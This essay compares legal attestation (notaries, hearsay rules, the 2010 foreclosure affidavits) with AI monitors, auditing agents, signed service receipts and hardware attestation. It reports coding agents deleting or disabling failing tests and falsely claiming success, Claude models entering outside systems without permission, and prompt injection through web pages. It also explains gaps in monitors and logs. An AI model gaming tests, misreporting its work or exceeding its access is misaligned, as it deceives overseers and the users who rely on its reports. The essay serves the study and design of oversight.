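# Attested testimony in law and the credibility of AI monitors

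## Testimony, attestation and AI monitors

Testimony is a statement that someone offers for others to believe because they trust its source. Courts depend on it because judges and jurors did not see the events they rule on, and commerce does too, since a bank in one city cannot watch a seller sign a deed in another. Lawyers have built institutions to make this dependence reasonable, including notaries, records of who held a piece of evidence, tests for expert witnesses, oaths and cross-examination.

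AI developers now rely on similar statements from machines. An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks by running commands, editing files and using websites. Agents do far more than people can review, so developers have other AI systems read the records and report what the agents did. A person who receives such a report is roughly in a juror's position, because she was not there and must decide how far to believe a source she cannot fully check.

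### Statements and traces

Jurors can assess some evidence, such as a physical trace, without trusting a speaker. *Machine Testimony* (Roth, Yale Law Journal, 2017) gives the example of a bloodstained knife, allegedly from a murder defendant's purse. The prosecution must first authenticate the knife by showing that it is the one from the purse, which may itself require witnesses. The jurors can then look at the blade and reason for themselves.

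Suppose instead that a neighbour testifies that she saw the defendant leave the house with a knife. The jurors have nothing to inspect. They may reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion because the neighbour is not credible.

An attestation is a formal, signed statement that the signer perceived or checked something specific. A notary attests when she certifies that two named people signed a contract in front of her on a certain day. This is still testimony, since the reader was not in the room, but the form makes clear who is vouching and for what. *Los instrumentos públicos en el derecho chileno* (Meneses Pacheco, 2022) discusses at length the nineteenth-century Spanish jurist Florencio García Goyena, who held that a notary deserves belief about what he saw and heard: that the parties made the contract, when they made it, and what they declared. The notary's attestation does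 not establish that the seller's declarations were true.

Machines fit awkwardly into this scheme. In 2015, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, who was charged with re-entering the United States illegally and insisted that the officers had arrested him in Mexico. An officer had typed satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a labelled tack on the map north of the border. The judges accepted that the tack made a "clear assertion". They said it would have been classic hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true, if a person had placed it by hand. But they treated it as the product of a mechanical process, like physical evidence, and thought the rules of authentication were sufficient.

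Roth thinks this is confused. A digital tack differs from the knife because nobody can tell whether it is in the right place by examining it. Its accuracy depends on the satellites, the software and the officer's typing. Roth argues that the need to test a source's credibility should depend on whether testing would help people avoid wrong conclusions, not on whether the source can think or intend to lie.

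Roth rejects the objection that a machine's output is really its programmer's statement, because designing a machine to observe events is not the same as observing them. In a case about a gas chromatograph that had detected drugs in a blood sample, the Fourth Circuit similarly reasoned that the technicians could neither affirm nor deny the result from their own knowledge and could only refer to the machine's printed data. Roth's argument is even stronger for an AI system that reads agents' records, since its developers will usually not have read the record in question.

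### Four ways a witness can mislead

Evidence scholars sort the failings of human witnesses into four kinds. The neighbour may be lying (insincerity). She may have seen a different woman in bad light (misperception). She may have seen the right woman on another evening and confused the days (faulty memory). Or she may have said "knife" and meant a butter knife (ambiguity, which some writers call a problem of narration or language use). Lawyers call these the "hearsay dangers", a name Roth considers misleading because they are present in all human testimony, in court or out.

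Each danger has a legal device that addresses it most directly. Courts discourage insincerity by requiring an oath, and the state can prosecute a witness for perjury. Courts guard against misperception by requiring personal knowledge of the facts, and the opposing lawyer can ask how far away the witness was and how good the light was. Disclosure rules such as the US Jencks Act help expose faulty memory by obliging prosecutors to hand over a witness's earlier statements, so that the defence can show where the account has changed. Live questioning can help resolve ambiguity because a lawyer can ask the witness what she meant.

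Cross-examination offers some protection against all four dangers, which helps explain its prestige. Roth notes, however, that courtroom safeguards are not necessarily the most effective way to test credibility in every setting. This matters for AI systems, which Roth says have counterparts to these dangers but which nobody can put under oath in any ordinary sense.

### Fixed weights and free evaluation

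One way to decide how much testimony is worth is to fix its weight in advance. From the thirteenth century until the French Revolution, courts in continental Europe followed Roman-canon law, rules of proof that scholars had assembled from Roman and church law. Damaška's *Evaluation of Evidence* explains that for crimes punishable by death or serious bodily punishment, a conviction required "full proof", which meant either a confession or two unimpeachable eyewitnesses to the crime, each counting as half a proof.

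Documents had fixed weights too, chiefly in civil disputes over contracts and wills. The thirteenth-century jurist Guilelmus Durantis wrote that a notary's document deserved belief without further support, and the later Spanish writer Juan de Hevia Bolaños equated one such document with two witnesses. The ranking of documents against witnesses changed over time. According to Meneses Pacheco, witnesses outranked documents in the late Middle Ages, and the jurist Bartolus allowed three or four witnesses who agreed to defeat a notarial document. France reversed the order in 1566 with a royal ordinance that required people to put contracts worth more than a hundred livres before a notary and witnesses, and barred courts from hearing oral testimony that went beyond the written terms. The maxim that witnesses beat documents gave way to its opposite, *lettres passent témoins* ("documents beat witnesses").

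Under the alternative, free evaluation, the judge or jury gives each piece of evidence whatever weight it seems to merit in the case at hand. French revolutionaries brought this principle to the continent, where it now prevails. Originally, judges did not have to explain their inner conviction, but continental judges today generally have to give reasons.

Damaška argues that judges in the older system were only partly bound to count witnesses mechanically. The rules never forced a judge to impose a blood punishment on the word of two eyewitnesses he found unreliable, because he first had to satisfy himself that they were unimpeachable. But the rules could forbid him to impose it when he had only one witness, even if he was certain of guilt. Courts got around this prohibition by imposing milder penalties on weaker proof, or by leaving the accused neither convicted nor fully acquitted.

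Damaška thinks well-chosen rules that block a decision could still be useful, and increasingly so as science addresses more of the questions that judges now settle by intuition. In New York, for example, a court still may not convict on an accomplice's testimony without corroboration. Roth suggests similar corroboration rules for some machine evidence.

An organisation that uses AI monitors faces the same choice. It could treat an alarm as decisive and cut off the flagged agent's access automatically, let a manager weigh each alarm freely, or forbid anyone to take a serious step on an alarm alone. The legal history gives most support to the third option for grave and irreversible steps, though it also shows that people who feel sure of guilt look for ways round such a rule. An automatic but reversible suspension is easier to defend where delay is the greater danger, as when an agent seems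 to be breaking into a system.

### AI monitors, auditing agents and agents' own reports

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags suspected misconduct. It usually works from a transcript, the stored record of the other system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text (the working notes a model writes before it acts) and tool calls (the commands it issues).

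Some monitors approve or deny an action before it happens. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and used to need a person's approval to step outside it. A separate agent can now give or refuse that approval. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent considered the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without the reviewing agent, the user would have been interrupted 720 times, and Trębacz and colleagues observe that frustrated users tend to switch the restrictions off.

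Other monitors read sessions afterwards and pass suspicious ones to people. In March 2026 SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade news site, reported on a monitor that OpenAI had run for five months over tens of millions of internal coding sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no conversation triggered one of the highest severity. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a more elaborate, layered system that the company had in place by late October. The bottom layer consists of activation probes, which look for warning signs in a model's internal numerical states. The next layers are a model that reviews behaviour, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, after which people respond. Whether anyone steps in before an incident grows depends on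 these reports.

Developers mostly run AI monitors themselves, on their own agents. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that these monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own internal models. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the companies and test claims about the monitors, such as that they cover every place where agents run, would catch a rogue agent, and deserve trust. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also treats close monitoring as central while a model is in use inside the company.

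Outside evaluators use AI readers as well. In one investigation in 2026, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, had about 1,300 agent transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the small team delegated much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it.

An auditing agent investigates another model by questioning or testing it, then writes up its findings. Unlike a monitor, which works from what an agent has already done, it creates new evidence, as a detective does by interviewing a suspect. Its findings can bear on larger decisions, such as whether a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests and monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues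 that severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or conduct at odds with what the developer intended, is unlikely in its models. The argument draws on an alignment assessment. The report also covers automated monitoring of internal use and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment.

An agent also reports on its own work, typically in a closing message telling the user that the work is complete. The user relies on this report in deciding whether to accept the work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, had an AI judge look for "overselling", where an agent gives a false or overconfident account of its success. The judge found severe cases in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on who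 uses the agents and for what, though both figures are themselves an AI's testimony about other AIs.

### The altered test file

In one of Zhang's cases, a user asked a coding agent to update a set of integration tests, which automatically check that the parts of a program work together. The agent could not convert one of the tests and deleted it. It recorded the deletion in its reasoning text and noted that the test had been failing. But in its summary to the user, it put a tick beside "Integration Tests Converted".

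In a simplified version, which this report uses as its standard example, a company asks a coding agent to repair its payment software. One test keeps failing, so the agent edits the test file until the test no longer runs, then tells the company that the repair succeeded. A monitor reads the transcript and reports that the agent altered a test file and then claimed success. An engineer has to decide whether to reject the work, suspend the agent or warn a customer.

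The altered file is a physical trace, and the engineer can compare it with the old version. The agent's closing message and reasoning text are testimony, however candid the reasoning looks. The monitor's report is testimony about all three. If an auditor later signs a statement that she compared the two versions of the file, her statement is an attestation. The monitor's report includes the claims that the file changed and that the agent misled the company. Anyone can verify the first claim, but the second takes judgment, since the test may have been obsolete and the company may have asked for its removal.

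With a single report, the engineer can simply open the file. With thousands she cannot, and she is left with the question that Hall and Thompson put in the minds of METR's investigators: how could they know that their AI was telling them the truth about the other AI? She needs to know five things:

- Who says so. The engineer needs to know which model wrote the report, who ran it and on what instructions, and whether it comes from the same developer as the agent it accuses.
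- From what records. A monitor that saw only the closing message in Zhang's case would have found a tick and nothing amiss. The reasoning text and the file changes told a different story.
- Whether the records are whole. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts that turned up three cases of Claude models entering outside systems without permission. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR, and a fourth case was among them. However well the AI had read the first batch, it could not have found that case there. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.
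- How often such reports are wrong. This means both how many real cases the monitor flags and how many innocent sessions it flags along with them.
- Who answers for an error. If the engineer suspends a blameless agent and a customer loses money, or trusts a clean report and ships broken payment software, the monitor cannot pay damages or go to prison. Roth holds that a programmer may be legally responsible for a machine's harmful output without being the source of what it says. For an AI monitor the candidates include the developer that built it, the company that ran it and anyone who signed its findings.

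## What a notary certifies

An engineer who receives a monitor's report needs to know who vouches for which parts of it. Continental European law has dealt with the same problem in documents for centuries. When a notary draws up a contract of sale, a court must accept some of the contract's statements as true but may doubt others, depending on what the notary saw, heard and did.

### From private scribes to public faith

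In Rome, private professionals called *tabelliones* drafted contracts and wills. Fernández de Buján (2001), in *Fides publica e instrumenta publice confecta en Derecho Romano*, explains that the emperors came to supervise them closely but never made them officials. A tabellio's document carried more weight than a private paper and less than a magistrate's record, and courts fully accepted it only with further support. The tabellio could swear to his part in it, witnesses or a comparison of handwriting could support it, or a magistrate could enter it in the public archives with a scribe and three town councillors present.

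Medieval notaries acquired the authority that the tabelliones had lacked. *Study on the Definition of Notarial Authentic Act and Annex on Costs*, a paper by the international union of notaries (UINL), traces this authority to a staged lawsuit. One party made a claim before a judge, the other accepted it, and the judge checked that the arrangement was lawful, which gave their agreement the force of a judgment. Notaries gradually took over the judge's role.

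Public faith is the legal rule that courts accept what a notary certifies as true until someone proves it false in the prescribed way. In *The Public Authority of the Acts of Notaries and Registrars*, Carral y de Teresa (1957) writes that under Mexican law this authority depends on whether the notary met the legal requirements, regardless of how persuasive the document is. Public faith is therefore a remnant of the older practice of giving evidence fixed weights, in legal systems where judges otherwise evaluate evidence freely. A judge who privately suspects that a deed was signed a week late must still accept the date in it until a party proves it false.

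### A notarial act, step by step

In a house sale, the notary first establishes who the seller and buyer are. She may use identity cards, electronic identification or witnesses who know them, but UINL insists that she cannot leave the identification to a tool. If she doubts an electronic check, she has to verify it by her own means.

The notary then judges whether both parties have the capacity to make the contract and are acting freely, which the UINL thinks she can do only in direct contact with them. In Spain, according to Rivero Silva's *The good (civil law?) notary* (2026), a notary will send relatives out of the room if they press an elderly woman about her will, and will turn away parents who try to sell their child's property on terms that hurt the child. The notary also examines the title deeds and refuses to act if the transaction is unlawful or likely to mislead others.

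Next, in Germany, the parties must hear the text read aloud in the notary's presence, approve it and sign it. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, explains that the law requires a notary for important transactions so that the parties get expert advice, the text matches what they intend, and the wording is clear. Since 29 December 2025 German notaries have been able to do this without paper. *Elektronische Präsenzbeurkundung (ePb)* (2025), a circular from the Bundesnotarkammer, the federal chamber of notaries, sets out the procedure. The parties still come to the office, where the notary reads the text from a screen and can type in changes as they come up. The parties then sign on a pad, and the notary adds an electronic signature.

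The notary's signature turns the text into a notarial act, a document that a notary draws up or certifies in the form the law prescribes. From then on, UINL regards her as its author, fully responsible for it even if someone else wrote the draft.

The notary keeps the original under a number in a register and issues copies. In the Mexican system that Carral y de Teresa describes, notaries had to fill their record books in strict order of date and number, which makes it hard to backdate an act or remove one. In the German electronic procedure, the notary must insert the register number before she signs, because adding it afterwards would invalidate her signature. An annex that forms part of the contract, such as a site plan, must be in the same file, or the signature does not cover it. Since nobody can tell an electronic original from its copies, German law treats the file in the official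 electronic archive as the original.

### What the act proves

A notarial act proves what the notary did or perceived, and that the parties made the declarations it records, but not that those declarations are true. This general rule matches García Goyena's view. Suppose a notarial deed records that the seller appeared on 3 March, that he declared the roof sound, and that the buyer handed him a cheque in front of the notary. The deed proves that he appeared, made the declaration and received the cheque, but not that the roof is sound. If he had instead told the notary that he received the cheque a week earlier, the deed would prove only that he said so.

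*Il Codice Civile Italiano* reproduces article 2700 of Italy's civil code, under which a public act is full proof that it comes from the official who drew it up, that the parties made their declarations, and that the official did or witnessed whatever else she attests to. La Nuova Procedura Civile's *Atto pubblico* (2018) reports a ruling by the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, that left judges free to weigh the content of the parties' declarations.

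In France, article 1371 of the civil code gives the same protection to what the official personally did or established. *Authentic Acts in Europe*, a guide to national rules by Notaries of Europe, states that what people told the notary has no enhanced weight if she did not verify it herself.

In France, a party who disputes a protected statement must bring an *inscription de faux*, a special action for forgery, rather than simply call a witness who remembers the day differently. Petroff Law Firm's *Article 303 of the French Code of civil procedure* gives the rule that the public prosecutor must be notified of the action. Italy has an equivalent, the *querela di falso*. *Les modes de preuve administres* (2022) links the difficulty of the challenge to the notary's official standing, and notes that forging a public document can carry up to fifteen years in prison.

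In Germany, a party needs no special action to challenge a notarial act. Section 415 of the code of civil procedure, which appears in English in *Legal Evidence in Germany*, makes a public record full proof of a declaration made before the official, but lets the other side prove that the official recorded it wrongly. Notaries of Europe explain that a party can do this in any case where the document comes up. This is relevant to anyone considering a privileged status for machine reports, because it shows that a record can carry strong evidential weight and still be corrected in ordinary proceedings.

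Officials also record conclusions from their own inquiries. Foroeuropeo's *Verbale di immissione in possesso* summarises a 2020 Court of Cassation ruling on the record of taking possession of expropriated property. Under that ruling, what the official personally observed binds the court unless a forgery action succeeds. The court treats the official's account of an inquiry they carried out as inherently reliable, but specific contrary evidence can rebut it.

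States of mind are hard to certify because a notary has to assess them but cannot see them. According to Carral y de Teresa, a notarial act in Mexico is full proof that the parties entered into it freely. French courts are more cautious and let heirs use ordinary evidence to contest a notary's remark that a testator was of sound mind, because the remark is the notary's opinion.

### The American notary public

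A notary public in the United States has a much smaller job. She mostly takes acknowledgments, in which people confirm that a signature is theirs, and administers oaths for affidavits, which are written statements that the signer swears are true. As Rivero Silva describes it, she guarantees that a particular person appeared before her and signed or swore something. She does not draft the document, need not understand it, and does not guarantee that the signer has mental capacity, is acting freely or is doing something lawful.

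Notaries' training fits the job they do in each jurisdiction. Rivero Silva reports that New York gives candidates a 40-question multiple-choice exam and Florida requires a three-hour online course, whereas Spanish candidates study full time for four and a half years on average.

When a notary in Quebec signs a deed for the land register, her signature alone attests that she has verified the parties' identity and capacity and that the document expresses their will (Gouvernement du Québec, 2022). A commissioner for oaths also signs, but the Ministère de la Justice du Québec tells commissioners that they need not check whether the sworn statement is accurate. A reader who does not know that a commissioner signed could easily assume the signer had made the checks a notary makes.

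Even a full civil-law notary sometimes gives a statement official form without certifying that it is true. In Italy, heirs may use an "act of notoriety", in which two witnesses solemnly declare, for example, who a dead person's relatives are. According to Notaries of Europe, the witnesses alone are liable for these statements.

American courts have nothing quite like public faith, but Rule 902 of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes some documents "self-authenticating", so the party offering one need not produce separate evidence that it is genuine. The rule covers public documents under seal and documents that carry a notary's certificate of acknowledgment. Since December 2017 it has also covered two kinds of digital evidence if a qualified person certifies them: records from an electronic process that produces accurate results, and data copied from a device or file and identified by a digital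 method. A company could use these provisions to authenticate an AI agent's transcript without calling an engineer to testify.

But Rule 902 only spares the party from having to offer outside evidence that the transcript is authentic. The opponent may still argue that the transcript is fake, that it is hearsay, or that it is genuine but wrong, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. An Italian judge is not free to weigh a notary's account of what happened in the notary's office in this way.

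Continental notaries believe that their more expensive checks pay for themselves. UINL maintains that checking legality in advance makes disputes statistically negligible, and Bormann and Bender (2024), in *Judge Without Lawsuit*, argue that a notary's work saves the parties the cost of later lawsuits. Both are interested parties, and the German chamber of notaries supported the book. Rivero Silva finds no evidence that common-law countries are less secure, since they rely more on remedies and professional accountability after the event. However, Rivero Silva also cites Dutch research that reported that service quality declined after the Netherlands began opening up the profession in 1999. The comparison is hard to settle because the countries differ in so many other ways.

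### The foreclosure affidavits

The weakness of a thin attestation became obvious in 2010. In many American states, a lender must go to court to take the house of a borrower who has stopped paying. To win without a trial, the lender usually files an affidavit in which an employee swears, from personal knowledge of the lender's records, how much the borrower owes. A notary certifies that the employee swore to the affidavit and signed it in the notary's presence. After the housing crash, lenders needed enormous numbers of these affidavits.

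Jeffrey Stephan led a team that handled foreclosure documents at GMAC Mortgage. Homeowners' lawyers questioned him under oath in December 2009 and June 2010, and he testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute during normal working hours. He did not read the affidavits through, check that the exhibits were attached, or sign in front of a notary. In September 2010 GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and several other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures. Maine's highest court called the practice reprehensible when it ruled on one of Stephan's affidavits in *Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury* (2011).

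Misconduct at DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, was worse. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty in 2012 to a scheme that the US Justice Department said produced more than a million fraudulently signed and notarised documents. One former temporary worker told CBS's *60 Minutes* that he earned ten dollars an hour for signing another person's name, and that DocX expected at least 350 signatures an hour.

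In 2012 five large mortgage companies agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over these affidavits and other abuses.

Most of the borrowers probably did owe the money. Federal regulators sampled nearly 2,800 foreclosure files at 14 mortgage companies and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, although a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. But Stephan's signature attested to a reading he had not done, and the notary's attested to a meeting that had not happened. A judge could not have told from such affidavits whether the debt they stated was correct.

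Signers had too many affidavits to check them honestly, since nobody can compare a loan file with an affidavit in a minute. A notary who insisted on watching every signature would have slowed the whole process. Neither notaries nor signers earned anything by finding a mistake. Many of the notaries worked for the company whose papers they certified, and state law usually limits a notary's fee to a few dollars. The courts received papers in proper form, and most borrowers never contested them. The practice came to light largely because a few lawyers asked a signer to describe his working day.

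### What an AI monitor could certify

Suppose the monitor's full report in the payment software case is that the test file changed at 10:02, the agent told the company the repair had worked, and the agent meant to deceive.

A notary could certify a statement such as "The file changed at 10:02" if she had watched the change or could check it against a reliable record. The agent's message is a declaration. Someone who saw it arrive can certify its wording and that the agent sent it, but this does not establish whether the software works.

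The claim "The agent meant to deceive" falls outside both categories, because nobody perceives an intention. This holds even when the agent's reasoning text is as frank as in Zhang's case of the deleted test. A monitor could certify that the words are in the transcript, but the intention to deceive has to be inferred from them. That inference is reasonable, but it deserves at most the treatment that the Italian court gave to an official's inquiries. Specific evidence should be able to overturn it, such as an earlier message in which the company asked the agent to drop the test.

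Unlike a notary, a monitor is usually not present at the event, although all this assumes that it is. The notary sees the seller and his passport, and can ask him what he means. A monitor that reads a transcript afterwards sees text that the operator's software recorded and passed on. Strictly, it can certify only that the transcript it received contains an entry, timed at 10:02, for a command that changes the test file. It has to trust the operator's records on whether the command took effect, whether the clock was right and whether the software left anything out. Under the French rule, these matters would count as things that someone told the notary, with no enhanced weight. Cryptographic "notarisation" can show that nobody altered a record after it was sealed, but not that the record was true when it was sealed.

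Notaries rely on instruments too. Someone else made the passport a notary checks, and the German notary's signature depends on software she cannot inspect. The difference between a notary and a monitor is partly one of degree. But the notary chooses how to check and must look further when she has doubts, while a monitor normally accepts the transcript it is given.

Developers can narrow the gap. The agent that approves or denies Codex's actions in advance is closer to a notary at a signing than is a monitor that reads the log the next morning, although it too depends on an accurate description of the action. A monitor with its own access to the company's files could compare the test file with the previous version and observe the difference directly. It would then depend on the records only for when the change was made and who made it. If its report separated what the monitor inspected itself,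 what it took from the transcript and what it concluded, the engineer would know which sentences to check.

None of this would justify giving a monitor's report public faith. The law grants notaries that privilege because they train for years, work under state supervision, keep numbered registers and face the threat of prison, and the privilege covers only what they did or perceived. A monitor today is more like a tabellio. Its report can deserve more attention than a stranger's note but still need outside support, such as a comparison with the altered file or a copy of the transcript in an archive the operator cannot edit.

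The foreclosure affidavits are a warning mainly about the people around the monitor. Earning ten dollars an hour won't lead a machine to skip pages, though it can miss things for other reasons, and it can get through far more transcripts than any team of clerks. The problem arises if a company asks an engineer to countersign the results. At a thousand reports a day, she would have less than half a minute for each, less than Stephan had, and her signature would be worth no more than his. She would do better to pick twenty reports at random, open the files, and sign only for those.

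## Signed receipts and confidential AI inspectors

The monitor in the payment software case reads a transcript that the agent's operator recorded and could have edited. Cryptographic tools can expose later edits, and some researchers want to remove the operator's control over the recording. Others are building AI inspectors that read a company's secrets and disclose only an agreed finding. These designers use legal terms such as notarisation, witness and attestation, but often in a narrower sense than the law does.

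### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length that works as a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one word or a whole transcript. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If the company noted the hash of its test file on Monday, it can hash the file again on Friday and compare the two to see whether the file has changed, though it can't learn from them what changed or who changed it.

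A valid digital signature shows that someone who held a particular private key signed this exact file. The signer keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the matching public key. She uses the private key to compute a signature from the file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The signature doesn't prove that the key's owner made it, since the key could have been stolen, or that the statements in the file are true.

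Signatures do not stop people from deleting a record, or from signing a new version and discarding the old one. An append-only public log makes both much harder. Suppose a log has four entries, A, B, C and D. The log keeper hashes each entry to get a, b, c and d. She then hashes a and b together to get ab, c and d together to get cd, and ab and cd together to get a single value, the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. Changing one letter of C changes c, cd and the root.

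A reader can check that C is in the log with only C, d and ab. She hashes C, combines the result with d, combines that with ab, and compares the outcome with the published root. In a log of a million entries, she would need about 20 hashes instead of two. She can also check that the log has only grown. Its root was ab when it contained just A and B. If she kept that value, the log keeper can give her cd, and she can confirm that ab and cd together produce the new root. A match shows that the first two entries are still there, unaltered.

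This only works if people keep the old roots. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns that without them, a log keeper could tamper with a record and recalculate the whole tree, and nobody could tell. A log keeper might also show different logs to different people. In a draft standard for public logs of website certificates, Laurie explains that readers can catch this by comparing roots. Some logs have independent witnesses sign each root for the same reason.

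The engineers behind that standard called their working group "Public Notary Transparency", but a log keeper, who doesn't have to check what an entry says, does much less than a notary. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates the checks needed to confirm that a log is working correctly from the check that its entries are safe to rely on, and notes that people often do some of these checks and forget the rest.

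### Receipts from the services an agent uses

Companies usually monitor an AI agent by recording activity in its own software or on the operator's network. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects that the evidence about the agent's conduct then comes from the agent or its operator. An attacker who takes control of the agent, for instance by planting instructions in a web page it reads, may also control the code that writes the log. An operator with something to hide can rewrite the log before the customer sees it, and publishing a hash of the log afterwards would only show that the false version hasn't changed since.

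Figuera proposes that the services the agent calls keep the records. A coding agent uploads files to a hosting service and may send messages or make payments through others, and each service receives the agent's call. Figuera compares these services to the witnesses who pressed their seals into Mesopotamian clay contracts around 3000 BCE, and to the strangers' iPhones that report the position of a lost Apple AirTag.

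The protocol, called Sello, has four main properties. The receiving service signs the receipt, because it observed the call and the operator does not have its key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner, meaning the person or company the agent works for, can read it. It publishes the encrypted receipt in an append-only log whose roots independent witnesses sign. The owner can then find, check and decrypt the receipts without the operator's help. Each property partly depends on the others. For example, nobody could safely put unencrypted receipts in a public log.

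Suppose that the payment company is the owner, that another firm operates the agent, and that the agent has just disabled the test and is uploading the edited file to a hosting service. The call would go through Sello like this:

1. The agent already carries an authorisation token, a signed digital pass that includes the payment company's public encryption key and can list the logs to use.
2. The agent presents the token with its upload. The hosting service checks the signature on the token and takes the company's key from it. If the operator had substituted its own key to intercept the receipts, the signature would no longer match.
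3. The service accepts or refuses the upload. It writes a short record with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of what it received and sent back, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the record with the company's key, signs the sealed package with its own key and submits it to a log, which returns a proof of inclusion.
5. Later, the company hashes its copy of the token and searches the log for that value. It checks the proof against a witnessed root, looks up the service's public key in a registry, checks the signature and decrypts the record.

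The record contains only a hash of the file, so the company also needs the file itself. If the version with the disabled test has the same hash, the company knows that the agent uploaded exactly that version, whatever is in the transcript. The company now has an outsider's observation in place of the operator's declaration. The receipt doesn't show when or why the agent edited the file, or what it told the company afterwards.

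Sello uses the log's clock, rather than the service's, to decide which receipts to reject after someone steals a service's key. A thief can put any date on a forged receipt but cannot change when the log accepted it. If the theft happens on Monday and the service revokes the key on Thursday, Sello will accept forgeries logged in between and reject later ones. Mexican notaries' numbered record books guard against backdating in much the same way.

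Receipts take little computation to produce. Figuera timed the cryptographic work on a laptop, with a simulated log on the same machine. Creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each receipt was 467 bytes, and an owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds. These timings leave out the time to reach a real public log, but a service could submit its receipts in the background.

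### Where the receipts run out

Figuera acknowledges that the scheme has gaps, the most basic being that an action produces no receipt unless the agent calls a participating service. In the payment case, the agent edited the file on the operator's machine, so Sello would have recorded only the upload. If an agent deleted files locally or sent them to a service outside the scheme, the owner would see an empty log, as if the agent had done nothing. Figuera suggests that some services could send regular signals whether or not the agent called them, so that a missing signal would suggest interference, but admits that an operator could block those too. The owner also cannot be sure that a search of the log returned every receipt.

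A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. The owner's main protection is that a real action often involves several services. If the hosting service invented a paid order, the payment processor would have no receipt for it. This is little help when only one service is involved.

Even an honest hosting service has an interest in what its receipts record, whereas a notary at a house sale has no stake in the price. A service that lost a file, for example, has a reason to record that the upload failed. Its receipts are more like a shop's, which are good evidence of what the shop accepted but weaker evidence in a dispute with the shop.

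The largest practical problem is that services have no reason to issue signed receipts, and none did when Figuera finished the draft on 30 May 2026. Figuera thinks this could change if regulators required receipts, if payment systems for agents settled only with services that issue them, or if customers paid more for them. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logs for high-risk systems. The history of notaries supports using regulation, since home buyers in Germany go to a notary because the law requires it.

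Figuera compares Sello with seven similar schemes and finds that none has all four properties, mostly because the agent's platform or a gateway the operator controls signs the receipts. The score for one of them, Signet, looks harsh, because Figuera marks it as lacking signatures by the receiving service but describes its server as signing responses with its own key.

Even a few receipts would help a monitor, because it could compare them with the transcript. It would have good reason to investigate if a call to a participating service had no receipt, or if a receipt had no matching call.

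### What a secure chip can certify

Receipts concern the agent's actions. The engineer also needs to know which model wrote the monitor's report, and under what instructions. An operator could advertise a well-tested monitor but run a cheaper one, or none.

Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read or change. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses one to prove that an agent's response went through a particular safety check, or guardrail. The hardware hashes the program as it loads. After the program produces a response, the hardware signs a document containing this hash and a second hash that covers the request and the response. The user compares the first hash with one she computes from the published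 code, and checks the signature with a public key from the chip maker or cloud company. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a version in which she also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the document, so that nobody can pass off an old document as new.

Jin and colleagues attacked their own system by changing the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response, and the verification step caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the protected area made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower. It also required a machine that cost about 18 times as much as a basic one, though still only 19 cents per hour.

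The signature does not show that the guardrail was right. On a public test set, Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails used in the study, caught 54% of the unsafe content, and 41% of the items it flagged were safe. The hardware would sign those mistakes just as it would sign correct answers. Because the guardrail's code is public, a dishonest developer can also test attempts against it until something gets through. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

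The experiments also show how easily a reader could overestimate what the chip has certified. The protected program called AI models that ran on other companies' servers, so the chip certified the program but not the models.

To certify the model as well, a developer has to run it inside the protected area. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attestable Audits* with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a small open model. Their system hashes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the test code and the test questions. It then runs the test and publishes a signed document that links those hashes to the score. A user can later get proof that the model answering her is the one that was tested. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected area, $2.61 on similar processors without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues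 expect graphics chips with built-in protection to cut the overhead to perhaps fivefold. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recent Nvidia chips already offer such protection, usable at limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive.

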